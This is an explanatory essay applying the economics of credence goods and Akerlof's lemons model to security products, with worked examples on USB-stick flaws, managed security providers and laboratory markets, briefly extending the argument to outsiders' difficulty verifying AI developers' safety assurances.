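# Security as a credence good: hidden quality in security products and in assurances of AI safety

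## What buyers can and cannot know about security

People and firms buy locks, burglar alarms, antivirus software and firewalls (which filter the traffic entering a network), and they hire outside companies to run their defences. They want fewer and smaller losses from attacks, but most have no good way to find out whether they got that, either before they pay or years afterwards. Economists have studied markets with this feature since the early 1970s, often with car repair and medicine in mind, and their models predict that such markets supply too little quality and reward sellers for what they claim. Since about 2001 a small literature has applied these models to computer security. The same argument extends to AI safety, because outsiders also find it hard to check a developer's public assurances that an AI system is safe.

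### Three kinds of good

The economist Phillip Nelson drew the first distinction in 1970. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson 1974) restates it as a distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspecting a brand before purchase, and experience qualities, which the buyer learns only after buying. Nelson's examples are the style of a dress and the taste of a brand of canned tuna. A product is called a search good or an experience good depending on whether the buyer can judge its quality before buying or learns it through use.

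Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the credence good, a good whose quality, or whose need, the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example. Emons notes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work equally well whether the garage replaced the old ones too early or because they were faulty. The driver therefore cannot tell from how the car brakes whether the repair was needed.

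*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of "credence good". Some economists use the term for cases where buyers do not know what they need but can see afterwards how well off they are, as when a car runs or fails to run. Others use it for cases where buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. The classification applies to qualities and only loosely to whole products. A shopper can read the price of a can of tuna in the shop and learn its taste by eating it, but never learns how the fish was caught.

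What keeps sellers honest depends on the kind of quality. Buyers mostly catch lies about a search quality before the sale. For experience qualities, Nelson says the buyer's main power is to refuse to buy the brand again, and he thinks this is quite effective. He also argues that heavy advertising is a reason to try a brand, partly because the brands that buyers come back to have the most to gain from being remembered. With a credence quality this check mostly disappears, because buyers' reasons for coming back or staying away have little to do with the quality in question.

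### Why security tends towards the third kind

The case for buying protection looks like simple arithmetic, and Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, writes it down that way. An attack costs C when it happens, and it happens with probability p, so the buyer expects to lose C × p. A product that cuts the cost by a share S and the probability by a share s is then worth

C × p × (S + s − S × s)

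to the buyer. Suppose the cost is $1 million, the probability is 4% a year, and the product halves the probability while leaving the cost alone. The benefit is $20,000 a year. Companies do much harder sums than this, and Grigg asks why we do not see them doing this one. His answer is that nobody can pin down S and s, or collect enough events to estimate them.

Security is hard for buyers to judge partly because its benefit is an attack that does not happen. A buyer cannot tell an attack that the product deterred from one that nobody planned. Security is worse than car repair in this respect, because the driver at least finds out whether the car runs. It seems to be a credence good in both senses, because the firm does not know how much protection it needs and does not see how much it received. *Information Security as a Credence Good* (Ke, Hui and Yue, 2013) models both problems for firms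 that hand their security to an outside provider. These firms do not know whether they face a high or a low risk of attack, and they cannot verify how hard the provider works to protect them.

Buyers also learn very slowly from experience, because losses are rare and partly due to luck. Suppose product A leaves its buyer with a 2% chance of a breach each year and product B leaves a 4% chance. A buyer has one of them and initially thinks each is equally likely. A year without a breach has probability 0.98 under A and 0.96 under B, so it favours A by a factor of only 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02. Ten years in a row without a breach favour A by a factor of about 1.23, which raises the buyer's probability of having A from 50% to about 55%. To become 95% sure of having A, the buyer would need 143 years in a row without a breach, and even a buyer who did own A would have only about a 6% chance of going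 that long without one.

A breach is more informative, since it is twice as likely under B. One breach lowers the buyer's estimate of the chance of owning A from one in two to one in three, and it would then take about 34 clean years to get back to even. But over ten years about 18% of A's buyers suffer at least one breach, while about 66% of B's buyers suffer none. If equal numbers buy each product, more than a third of the people who blame their product after a breach in that decade own the better one, and about 45% of those who praise theirs after ten years without a breach own the worse one. Colleagues base their recommendations on this kind of experience.

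These figures assume that the buyer notices every breach. If half of them go unnoticed, the visible rates fall to 1% and 2%, and ten years without a noticed breach raise the guess to only about 52.5%.

They also assume that the 2% and the 4% stay constant. But adversaries study the product and look for ways around it, so last year's good record may be a poor guide to next year. Grigg compares a gate with a burglar alarm. The owner can test the gate by kicking it, but setting the alarm and hearing it beep doesn't show whether it reduces burglaries. The owner lacks the skills to test it by pretending to be a burglar. Hiring a real burglar is hardly better, since the owner can't be sure that he is competent, typical of his trade or truthful, and the next burglar will look for a different gap. Grigg's example from computing is two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity on top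 of a password. US banking regulators began to insist on it in late 2004. Within a year, and before the industry had acted, observers had spotted "man-in-the-browser" attacks, in which malicious software inside the customer's own browser tampers with the session after the customer has logged in.

The attacker also has the easier job. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but these figures do not follow from his assumptions.) A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 10,000 fixes that barely hinder the attacker. Anderson notes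 that if half of the dangerous bugs are of one type, a new compiler might remove them all at once, and that designers can sometimes keep the critical part of a system small enough to search properly. He does not expect such designs soon, because they would make life harder for the programmers whom platform vendors want to attract.

A breach is hard to trace to one product. An intruder may have got past a mail filter, an employee who clicked on a link, a server that lacked an update and a monitoring tool whose alert nobody read. Each vendor can blame the others, and each may be partly right. Emons gives a similar example from dentistry, in which a wisdom tooth was in perfect condition at the last check-up and hurts now. The pain does not prove that the dentist left anything undone.

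Buyers could in principle learn from each other. Among a thousand customers of each product, one would expect about 20 breaches in a year with A and about 40 with B, and luck would seldom hide a gap of that size. But this would take honest reports from comparable customers, and firms have good reasons to keep breaches quiet. Grigg argues that the bad publicity often does more damage than the theft, partly because competitors point at the victim to draw attention away from their own weaknesses. A California law of 2002, SB 1386, forced companies to notify people whose identity data they had lost. ChoicePoint, a data broker, disclosed a large breach in February 2005, and a wave of similar disclosures followed within the month. Grigg, writing in 2008, infers that breaches had been common all along and only the disclosure was new, though he calls his evidence anecdotal. Victims learn from these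 notices that a firm lost their data, but other buyers would also want to know which products the firm was using and how the intruder got past them.

### Checking a feature and checking an outcome

Buyers can learn some things about security products from independent tests. In 2007 a company sold Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after a set number of wrong passwords and had the approval of the French intelligence service. As Schneier (2007) recounts in *A Security Market for Lemons*, the Dutch technology site Tweakers examined one and found that it had no self-erase function, that a user could easily bypass the password, and that the data was unencrypted. The maker seems to have withdrawn the product.

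A competent tester could probably find out in an afternoon whether a USB stick encrypts its data at all, so for that tester encryption is close to a search quality. For an ordinary customer, it behaves like a credence quality until a tester publishes the answer. Even Schneier, a security professional, admitted that he could not say whether a rival stick from Kingston was any better than Secustick, since both came with the same algorithms and the same claims.

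Hardly anyone, expert or not, can check how much a security product reduces losses. Car owners have a similar problem on a smaller scale. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part shows that the mechanic changed something, but only a customer who can recognise a defect in it learns whether the change was necessary.

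How well a buyer can predict the outcome from a checked feature depends on the product. If the encryption on a USB stick is sound and the owner chose a decent password, whoever finds the stick cannot read it. The effect of a firewall or an intrusion detection system (software that watches a network for signs of attack) is harder to predict, because it depends on how the customer sets the product up, on the rest of the network and on what attackers decide to do. Schneier says such products are very hard to test well, and that by the time somebody has tested one, the vendor has a new version on the market. An encrypted stick is therefore a credence good only until an expert examines it, while a firewall remains one more or less permanently.

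Testing can also show more easily that a product is insecure than that it is secure. Tweakers needed one successful attack to show that Secustick was bad. If they had failed to break it, they would have shown only that they did not find a way in with the skills and time they had. On Anderson's figures, different testers find different bugs, so a clean result from one tester is weak evidence of what the next will find.

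Security is hard to measure, so reviewers measure what they can. According to Schneier, many comparisons of firewalls report packets per second, and comparisons of intrusion detection systems count signatures, the stored patterns of known attacks. Buyers accept these numbers because they have nothing better. They cannot learn how secure a product is from advertising either. Nelson thought that buyers could generally believe an advertisement about what a product is for, since the maker of a stomach remedy gains little by persuading people with athlete's foot to buy it. The claim that it is the most soothing remedy on sale carries no information, because the maker would say so even if it were the least soothing. Similarly, a buyer can probably trust a vendor's claim that its product is a firewall, but should learn nothing from the claim that it is the most secure one.

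### Terms and questions

Four more terms recur in the literature. Information asymmetry means that one side of a trade, usually the seller, knows more about quality than the other. The makers of Secustick, for example, presumably knew that it did not encrypt anything. Adverse selection is the tendency of a price or offer to attract the worse types when nobody can tell the types apart. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the "market for lemons", it leads sellers of better goods to withdraw. Moral hazard is taking less care because another party bears the cost or cannot see the effort. In Anderson's paper, computer owners might pay $100 to protect their own machines but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers using those machines against Amazon. A signal is a visible action that conveys quality because it costs a low-quality seller more than a high-quality one. A generous warranty might be one,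 since the seller of a bad product would have to pay out on it more often.

One disputed question is whether hidden quality drives better security products out of the market, and whether the answer changes if sellers are as ignorant as buyers, as Grigg believes they are. Another is whether certificates, product tests, labels, warranties or legal liability can supply the missing information, or at least make somebody pay when the protection fails. The same questions apply to AI developers' assurances. Some may resemble the claim that a USB stick encrypts its data, which an outsider with the right access can check. Others may resemble the claim that a firewall will prevent losses, and for those it is an open question whether audits, warranties or costly commitments can give outsiders good reason to believe them.

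## How hidden quality drives out better security products

Buyers who cannot judge a single product may still know roughly what the average product is worth. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that if they pay on that basis, the better products can disappear from sale. Its example is used cars, because an owner learns over time whether a car is sound, which a new buyer does not know. Explaining Akerlof's share of that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

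### Akerlof's result, step by step

Suppose the quality q of the cars in a town is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An owner values a car of quality q at q dollars, and a buyer values it at 1.5q dollars. If both sides could see q, every car would sell at some price between q and 1.5q, and the gain from trade would average $25 a car.

Now suppose that only the owners can see q. At a price p of $100 or less, an owner sells only if the car is worth no more than p to him, so the cars on offer run from 0 up to p. Their average quality is p/2, and a buyer values a car of average quality at

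1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p.

Whatever the price, then, buyers will pay only three quarters of it. A price of $75, for example, is what buyers would offer if they expected a car of average quality from the whole range. But owners of cars above 75 keep them at that price, the rest average 37.5, and buyers will pay only about $56. At $56 the better part of what remains leaves as well, and the average drops to about 28, worth $42 to a buyer. Each round takes a quarter off the price, and the only price at which it stops is zero. Nobody trades, although every car has a buyer who values it more than its owner does. (Akerlof ran quality from 0 to 2. The ratio of 1.5 is his.)

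The market does not always collapse completely. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, they would be willing to pay more than p at any price p, and every car would sell. The quality of the worst car also matters. If quality ran from 20 to 100, the spiral would stop at $60, because the cars from 20 to 60 average 40 and are worth $60 to buyers. Only the worse half of the cars would sell. If the lowest quality were about 33, every car would sell. The model therefore predicts that the best goods leave the market first, and that how many others follow depends on the gains from trade and on how bad the worst goods are.

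Akerlof concluded that when a seller passes off bad goods as good, the loss includes both what the cheated buyer overpaid and the honest sales that no longer happen because buyers have become wary.

### A strong and a weak security product

The model carries over to security with a few changes. Suppose a firm faces a 5% chance each year of a breach costing $2,000. A weak product cuts the chance to 4%, which is worth $20 a year to the firm, and costs the vendor $10 to supply. A strong product cuts the chance to 2%, which is worth $60, and costs the vendor $30. The strong product creates a net benefit of $30 and the weak one only $10, so an informed buyer and an honest vendor would choose the strong one.

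If buyers cannot tell the products apart, they will pay at most what the average product is worth to them. With a share s of strong products on the market, that is

20 + 40s.

A strong vendor covers its cost of $30 only if at least a quarter of products are strong. If one in five is strong, buyers pay $28, so the strong vendors lose $2 on each sale and withdraw, and the price falls to $20. Through this adverse selection, the market loses its strong products even though no vendor has made its product worse.

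Hidden quality can also create moral hazard, in which strong vendors stay in business but stop investing in quality because buyers cannot see whether they do. Suppose 100 vendors have one customer each and all sell the strong product. Buyers pay $60 and each vendor earns $30. A vendor that quietly switches to the weak product saves $20, but the average worth of the products, and so the price, falls by only 40 cents. The vendor therefore earns $19.60 more. Every other vendor gains the same amount by switching, so eventually all 100 sell the weak product at $20 and earn $10 each.

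The vendors themselves end up worse off, earning a third of what they would if all of them had kept quality up. Akerlof explains that the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers. If one vendor in the all-weak market upgraded, it would pay $20 for a change worth $40 to its customer but receive only 40 cents from the resulting rise in price.

In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore make the same distinction between hidden information, which causes adverse selection, as in the used-car market, and hidden action, which causes moral hazard, as when people become reckless once insured. In software, the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Most of the cost of a program goes into the first copy, so a vendor that has already built a strong product will keep selling it even if sales don't recover the development cost. It then spends less on the next version,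 or never writes one. Moral hazard is therefore probably a bigger problem for security software than the adverse selection in the used-car example.

The example also assumes that buyers know the share of strong products. Used-car buyers learn this roughly, because each eventually finds out what he bought, but security buyers may not. If half the products are strong at first and every vendor then cuts quality without anyone noticing, buyers will keep paying $40 for products worth $20.

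### Anderson's and Schneier's applications

In 2001, Anderson used Akerlof's model to explain why bad products tend to drive out good ones even in fairly competitive security markets. In the model, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons are worth $1,000 each. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Only lemons are for sale at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Anderson reported that information security professionals often complain of this pressure on price and quality in the products they buy. Looking back in *Security Economics* (2012), he wrote that the effect "applies in spades to security products".

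Anderson's argument is short, and he offered no data on prices or quality. He also assumed that each car is worth the same to its owner as to a buyer, so an owner who keeps a good car loses nothing. In Akerlof's version, the unsold cars are worth more to buyers than to their owners, so value is lost when owners withdraw them from the market. Security looks more like Akerlof's case, since a vendor has no use for unsold copies of its own firewall.

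In Anderson and Moore's example, users who cannot tell a good antivirus program from a bad one might as well buy the worse one for $10 as the better one for $20, so vendors compete on price alone.

Bruce Schneier's 2007 essay adds the vendor's side. Good security design takes time and means leaving out functions, and good testing takes longer still. The less secure product is therefore cheaper, reaches the shops earlier and has more features, and buyers can see all three advantages. More than a hundred firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and he says the few that won were easy to set up and use and did not annoy people, but were not the most secure. He says the same of antivirus software and intrusion detection. Reviews that scored firewalls on speed made this worse by giving vendors a reason to spend on it. He concludes that vendors have little incentive to invest in good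 products, and that those that do "tend to die a quiet and lonely death". The weak incentive to invest is moral hazard, and the failure of the vendors that do invest is adverse selection.

Schneier had watched these markets for years, but he gives no measurements of how secure the losing firewalls were, and he had been unable to rank even two USB sticks. Buyers may also have had good reasons for their choice. A firewall that is easy to set up is less likely to have a hole that its owner left by mistake, and some buyers would accept a little less protection for a lot less trouble even if they could see both. The firewall story fits both the lemons model and a market of well-informed buyers who care about convenience.

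Secustick, a USB stick that was supposed to erase itself but did not, is a cleaner case, because nobody would knowingly pay for protection that was absent. *Protected Memory Stick Easily Cracked* (Martin_Sturm, 2007), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, gives the price as $175 for one gigabyte and quotes the Dutch reviewers, who found that a small program could make the stick send its own unlock command without the password. According to a reader in the same thread who had read the review, a spokesperson replied that customers were happy with the level of protection. They may well have been, since the stick opened with the right password, and an owner who never lost it, or never heard what the finder did with it, had nothing to complain about.

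Secustick sold at a price that suggested quality. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the lemons model, in which bad goods sell at the price of bad goods. Such prices are to be expected if buyers do not learn even the average quality of the products on sale, so a high price is poor evidence of a healthy market in security products.

Good products had not disappeared either. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT tested eight USB sticks that their makers described as secure, including models from Kingston, MXI and Kobil. It assumed an attacker ready to spend 25,000 to 50,000 euros, such as a determined journalist. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports that some of the sticks proved safe if the owner followed the procedures, while others failed within five minutes. So good and bad sticks were sold under the same description, which economists call pooling. The test does not show whether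 there would have been more good sticks, or better ones, if buyers could have told good sticks from bad.

### Harm to others and the race to market

Anderson treats two other causes of weak security separately from hidden quality. One way to tell the three apart is to ask what would change if buyers could see exactly how good each product was.

If buyers could tell the strong product from the weak one, the lemons problem would go away. Buyers in the example above would pay $60 for the strong product and $20 for the weak one, and vendors would earn more by selling the strong one.

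Better information would change little where the harm falls on other people. Suppose that the strong product's extra benefit of $40 consists of $10 for the buyer and $30 for strangers whom attackers would otherwise have reached through the buyer's machine. If both products sell at cost, the weak one leaves the buyer $10 ahead and the strong one leaves him even, so he buys the weak one even though he understands the difference. Anderson compares this to a common on which a hundred peasants graze their sheep. Each peasant gets nearly all the benefit of adding a sheep and bears only a small part of the damage to the grass. A purchase can also benefit other people. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, a system against car theft. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, theft fell sharply because dealing in stolen cars had become too risky. Owners who never paid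 for Lojack presumably gained too, and for that reason too few people will buy it, however well they understand it.

Software firms race to market because their markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more to produce than the rest, and customers find it expensive to switch. Being early is therefore worth more than being careful. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational. He attributes the weak security of Windows 95 and 98 to Microsoft's need to attract programmers, because strict security makes their work harder. A buyer who knew exactly how weak Windows 95's security was might still have chosen it because it ran the programs he needed.

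A vendor racing to release a product will first cut whatever customers can't see, so hidden quality makes the race more damaging. Anderson and Moore add that sometimes the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is either. But bad security in a product is not in itself evidence of a lemons market, and an accurate label would not help the strangers in the example or the customers of a platform that had already won its market.

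### Repeat customers and brands

In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader named John Neystadt objected that a software vendor, unlike someone selling a used car, hopes to sell the next version to the same customer. He argued that a company that sells a lemon will therefore soon get a bad name and lose business. Akerlof himself listed brand names among the institutions that counteract hidden quality, because they give the customer "a means of retaliation".

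Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, find that reputation keeps a seller from cheating only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than what it would gain. The price therefore has to stay above cost, or the seller has nothing to lose. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise finds that high quality must sell at a premium, since otherwise sellers would cut quality and take the profit before buyers noticed.

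The two products above show how large the premium has to be. Say that a vendor charges P a year for the strong product and the interest rate is r. An honest vendor earns P − 30 a year for as long as it likes, which is worth (P − 30)/r today. A vendor that secretly supplies the weak product earns P − 10 a year. In each year there is a probability of about d that customers find out and leave for good, so its profits are worth about (P − 10)/(r + d). Honesty pays if

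P ≥ 30 + 20 × r/d.

At an interest rate of 10%, a vendor whose customers find out after a year on average (d = 1) needs to charge only $32. Reputation then keeps the vendor honest cheaply, as Neystadt supposed. If customers take 15 years on average, the vendor needs to charge $60, the most the strong product is worth to them. If they take longer, no price that they would accept keeps the vendor honest.

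Fifteen years might sound like plenty of time to find out. But the strong and the weak product here have the same breach rates, 2% and 4% a year, as products A and B in the earlier calculation, where near-certainty took 143 clean years. Real customers don't wait for proof, of course. Suppose that they simply leave after their first breach. The honest vendor then loses 2% of its customers a year and the cheating vendor 4%, and honesty pays if

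(P − 30)/(r + 0.02) ≥ (P − 10)/(r + 0.04).

At an interest rate of 10%, honesty pays only if the vendor can charge at least $150 for a product worth $60. At a price of $60, it pays only if the interest rate is 1% or less. A cheating vendor keeps a customer for 25 years on average instead of 50, but losses that far in the future are worth little today compared with an extra $20 every year. Honest vendors also lose customers after breaches, half as often as cheating ones.

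Theorists recognized that reputation has limits even for goods that are easier to judge than security products. Shapiro (1980), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, argued that reputation can do a lot to stop quality from deteriorating but cannot work perfectly. Rogerson (1980), in *Reputation and product quality*, allowed for buyers who misjudge a good even after consuming it. Security buyers seem to be an extreme example.

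The objection is much stronger if customers share what they know. Combined reports from many of them would expose a weak product within a year or two, putting the vendor back near the case where a price of about $32 is enough. On this account, the publication of failures keeps vendors honest, and a brand helps only because it tells people whom to blame. Firms mostly keep their breaches quiet, so outside testers do much of the publishing.

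In December 2009 the German security firm SySS announced that it could open encrypted USB sticks from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. Schneier (2010) explains in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* that the software on the computer checked the password and then sent the stick the same string of characters, whatever the password was. SySS wrote a small tool that made the software send this string for any password. All three were established brands with a great deal to lose, and all had sold sticks with the same gross flaw. An ordinary customer would not have noticed it in years of use.

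The three vendors reacted once the flaw was public, though IEEE Spectrum says they confirmed it "reluctantly". Kingston recalled three of the nine products in its secure range, while SanDisk and Verbatim offered software updates, according to iTWire, whose writer thought only Kingston had taken the matter seriously. This partly supports the reputation argument, since a well-known vendor will spend some money to protect its name after exposure. But fear of exposure had not led any of the three to find the flaw first.

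The exposure did not end the problem elsewhere, either. Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber (2011) report in *Programmed Insecurity* that SySS also cracked an encrypted stick from another maker, Trek Technology. A later stick, eyeDisk, was advertised by its maker as unhackable and unlocked when it recognised its owner's iris. TechRadar reports that a researcher found the scanner accepted his own eye about two times in three and correctly refused a picture of his child's similar eye. Meanwhile, the stick was leaking its password. An owner would soon have judged how well the scanner worked, and the maker's reputation would have rested on that.

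Buyers may also choose a brand for reasons other than security. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong. Such a customer does not leave after a breach, since he was partly paying for protection from blame. When a reader asked Schneier why he used PGPdisk, a disk encryption program, he said he did not rely on the company's reputation. He knew its chief technology officer and some of the programmers personally, and trusted them to build a secure product.

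## When the seller of protection also diagnoses the need for it

Many firms do not know how much protection they need, so they ask the company that hopes to sell it to them. A security company examines the firm's network, reports serious weaknesses and offers to deal with them for a monthly fee. The report may well be right, but the firm cannot tell, and the company earns more if the firm believes it. Patients and car owners face the same problem with doctors and mechanics, and economists have worked out how such sellers can cheat and what might stop them.

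### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

In the framework of Dulleck and Kerschbamer, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and knows only the odds. An expert finds out which it is by making a diagnosis. A cheap treatment fixes the minor problem and an expensive one fixes both. Suppose that a firm needs either a one-off correction of its settings or round-the-clock monitoring. The security company can then cheat in three ways:

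- Undertreatment: the firm needs monitoring, and the company only corrects the settings.
- Overtreatment: the firm needs the settings corrected, and the company installs monitoring.
- Overcharging: the firm needs the settings corrected and the company does just that, but it bills for monitoring.

Undertreatment and overtreatment waste money. Overcharging only moves money from the customer to the expert, although customers who fear being overcharged may put off buying. A car owner notices undertreatment, because the car still doesn't run, while the other two frauds leave him with a working car and a larger bill. Some evidence suggests that customers who know less get more treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to have one of seven major operations.

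Liability rules out undertreatment, which is giving the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one. A warranty is a form of liability that the seller takes on voluntarily. Verifiability rules out overcharging, which is billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. In theory, either safeguard is enough to make the expert choose the right treatment, because prices will adjust until the expert gains nothing by choosing the wrong one.

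Suppose the minor treatment costs the expert 2 and the major treatment costs 6, a fixed problem is worth 10 to the customer, and half of all customers have the major problem. Either side can refuse to trade and get 1.6.

Under verifiability, an expert who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 on either, and gains nothing from a false diagnosis. An expert who charges 6 and 8 earns 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, so they would always recommend the cheap one. Customers can work this out from the price list, so experts do best by adding the same markup to both treatments.

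Under liability, customers expect a bill for the expensive treatment whichever one they receive, and they will pay up to 8 for a guaranteed cure. The expert collects 8 either way and so gives the cheapest treatment that works, which is the right one. Overcharging continues, but it amounts to a flat fee that everyone expected.

With neither safeguard, the expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. Customers then have an even chance of a cure worth 10 and will pay at most 3.4. This leaves the expert 1.4, less than he gets by walking away, so nobody trades. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this a hidden-action version of Akerlof's lemons model.

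The theory also assumes that customers are alike and that, once diagnosed, they stay with the same expert. If a second diagnosis is cheap, a flat fee gives rivals a reason to take only the customers with minor problems. Experts then specialise, as backyard garages and certified dealers do to some extent, and customers with major problems pay for two diagnoses.

Neither liability nor verifiability works well as a safeguard in security. Liability requires proof that the treatment was insufficient. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that this is already hard with repairs, because a badly repaired machine may run for a while and a well repaired one may break for another reason. Extending liability over a longer period catches more bad repairs, but it also gives the owner less reason to look after the machine. Breaches are rarer than breakdowns and harder to trace to one cause, so a firm could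 seldom prove that it needed monitoring it did not get. As for verifiability, a client can check that monitoring software is running, but it is much harder to check whether anyone was paying attention to the alerts.

### A provider that knows its clients' risk

Ke and colleagues apply these ideas in a model of firms that hand their defences to an outside company, known as a managed security service provider. A single provider can diagnose each client's risk perfectly, while its many clients know only the average. Because clients cannot see the provider's effort, it would make none if it owed nothing after a breach. The contract therefore requires it to compensate clients for their losses, and in the solution it does so in full.

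Suppose each client has systems worth 100. Half of the clients face a 40% chance of attack, and the other half face a 10% chance. Protection of quality q stops an attack with probability q and costs ½cq², where c is 50 for the provider and 80 for a client that does the work itself.

A client that doesn't know its risk plans for the average chance of 25%. If it protects itself, its best choice is a quality of 25/80, or about 0.31, and its protection and remaining losses together cost it

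25 − 25²/(2 × 80) = 21.09.

This is also the most it will pay the provider, since full compensation makes the fee its only cost.

The provider chooses a quality of 0.8 for a high-risk client, which costs it 16 in effort and 8 in expected compensation. For a low-risk client it chooses 0.2, which costs 1 in effort and 8 in expected compensation. It can charge everyone 21.09, or it can tell clients their true risk and set two prices. But a client that knows its risk can also protect itself more sensibly, at a total cost of 30 if the risk is high and 9.375 if it is low, so the provider cannot charge more than those amounts.

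| | High-risk client | Low-risk client | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost | 24 | 9 | 16.50 |
| Profit at a single price of 21.09 | −2.91 | 12.09 | 4.59 |
| Honest price | 30 | 9.375 | 19.69 |
| Profit at honest prices | 6 | 0.375 | 3.19 |

Honesty costs the provider 1.41 per client, exactly the value of the information to a client protecting itself. The provider therefore prefers a single price that reveals nothing (the paper's Proposition 1). Setting two prices without diagnosing honestly would not work either, because clients would accept only the lower one.

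Clients of this provider still get the right protection, since the provider bears the losses. Low-risk clients pay 21.09 for something they could have managed for 9.375, and they subsidise the high-risk ones. Firms that protect themselves without knowing their risk choose a quality of 0.31, when a high-risk firm should choose 0.5 and a low-risk firm 0.125.

Now suppose that clients can pay an independent consultant for a second opinion. Ke and colleagues assume that it costs less than 1.41, since otherwise a client that protects itself would not find it worth buying. The provider can then no longer profit from its single price, because low-risk clients learn that they are low-risk and leave, and it loses 2.91 on each high-risk client that stays. It does better with two prices, 30 and 9.375. Clients accept the low price at once and get a second opinion when quoted the high one, which keeps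 the provider honest about their risk (Proposition 2).

However, clients who are quoted 30 have to check about 98% of the time to make lying unprofitable, because overcharging a low-risk client earns the provider 21 instead of 0.375. (The paper's printed formula omits a factor of one half and would give 96.5%.) The paper does not explain why clients would keep paying to check a provider that never lies. Any one of them could save the fee by trusting the provider, and once a few did so, lying would be profitable again. The result seems to require clients to check as a fixed policy.

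High-risk clients also have little reason to welcome honesty, because their bill rises from 21.09 to 30 plus the consultant's fee. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a laboratory study by Schneider, Meub and Bizer (2021) with a similar pattern, in which better-informed consumers did better overall but the high-risk ones lost money. It also cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in which letting consumers diagnose themselves did not improve outcomes, while online ratings did. This is some evidence against Proposition 2, at least outside security. Ratings are probably a weaker substitute in security, where customers have less to base them on.

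Proposition 3 assumes that the provider connects many clients to the same infrastructure, as real providers commonly do. A breach at one client then does some damage to all the others, and the provider has to pay for that too. Suppose the provider has eleven clients and a breach at one costs each of the other ten 1% of the value of its system. Each breach then costs the provider 110 instead of 100. When the provider chooses its best effort given this higher cost, a low-risk client costs it 9.79, more than the honest price of 9.375, while a high-risk client costs it 24.64 and pays 30.

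The provider was honest with low-risk clients only because it wanted to keep them, and now it would rather lose them. It can tell all its clients that their risk is high. Low-risk clients who check will leave, and any who don't check will pay 30 for a service that costs 9.79. High-risk clients check, find that the diagnosis was right, and stay. As long as there are enough of them, the provider charges everybody 30 and its diagnosis carries no information. Clients then have to pay the consultant to learn their risk, and low-risk clients lose access to a provider that can protect systems more cheaply than they can.

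Ke and colleagues remark that exaggerated risks seem common in reality, but they offer no data. Their case also depends on generous assumptions, most importantly that the provider fully compensates clients for their losses. If it paid for only half of each loss, it would halve its effort, lowering quality to 0.4 and 0.1, and the hidden risk would be a smaller problem than the poor protection. The model also assumes that every breach comes to light and that the provider knows each client's exact chance of attack, which is doubtful.

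### Laboratory markets

Dulleck and colleagues tested the two safeguards on 936 students, using the treatment costs and values given above. In groups of eight, four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. Sellers posted two prices, buyers decided whether to trade, and sellers then saw the buyer's problem, chose a treatment and sent a bill. After each round buyers learned their payoff, which showed whether the treatment had worked. The experiment covered all 16 combinations of four conditions, each present or absent: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers and the ability to recognise sellers.

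The theory predicts that no one trades without a safeguard, and that every buyer trades and gets the right treatment under liability, verifiability or both. The results below are from the basic version, where buyers could neither choose nor recognise their sellers.

| | Neither | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
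| Undertreatment, when the problem was major | 53% | ruled out | 60% | ruled out |
| Overcharging, when the problem was minor | 88% | 75% | ruled out | ruled out |
| Average profit of buyers | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Without liability, buyers earned less on average than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market. When no safeguard applied, sellers were more honest than the theory predicts, and about a quarter of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

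Verifiability failed partly because sellers rarely chose equal markups, which made up only about 4% of price lists. The most common list, 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, splits the gains evenly if the seller is honest but rewards the seller for undertreating. Even sellers with equal markups overtreated about 40% of the time. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers dislike earning less than their customers, and will sell an unnecessary treatment to prevent it when this doesn't reduce their own profit. With prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller earns 2 on either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem earns 6 from the cheap one and 2 from the expensive one.

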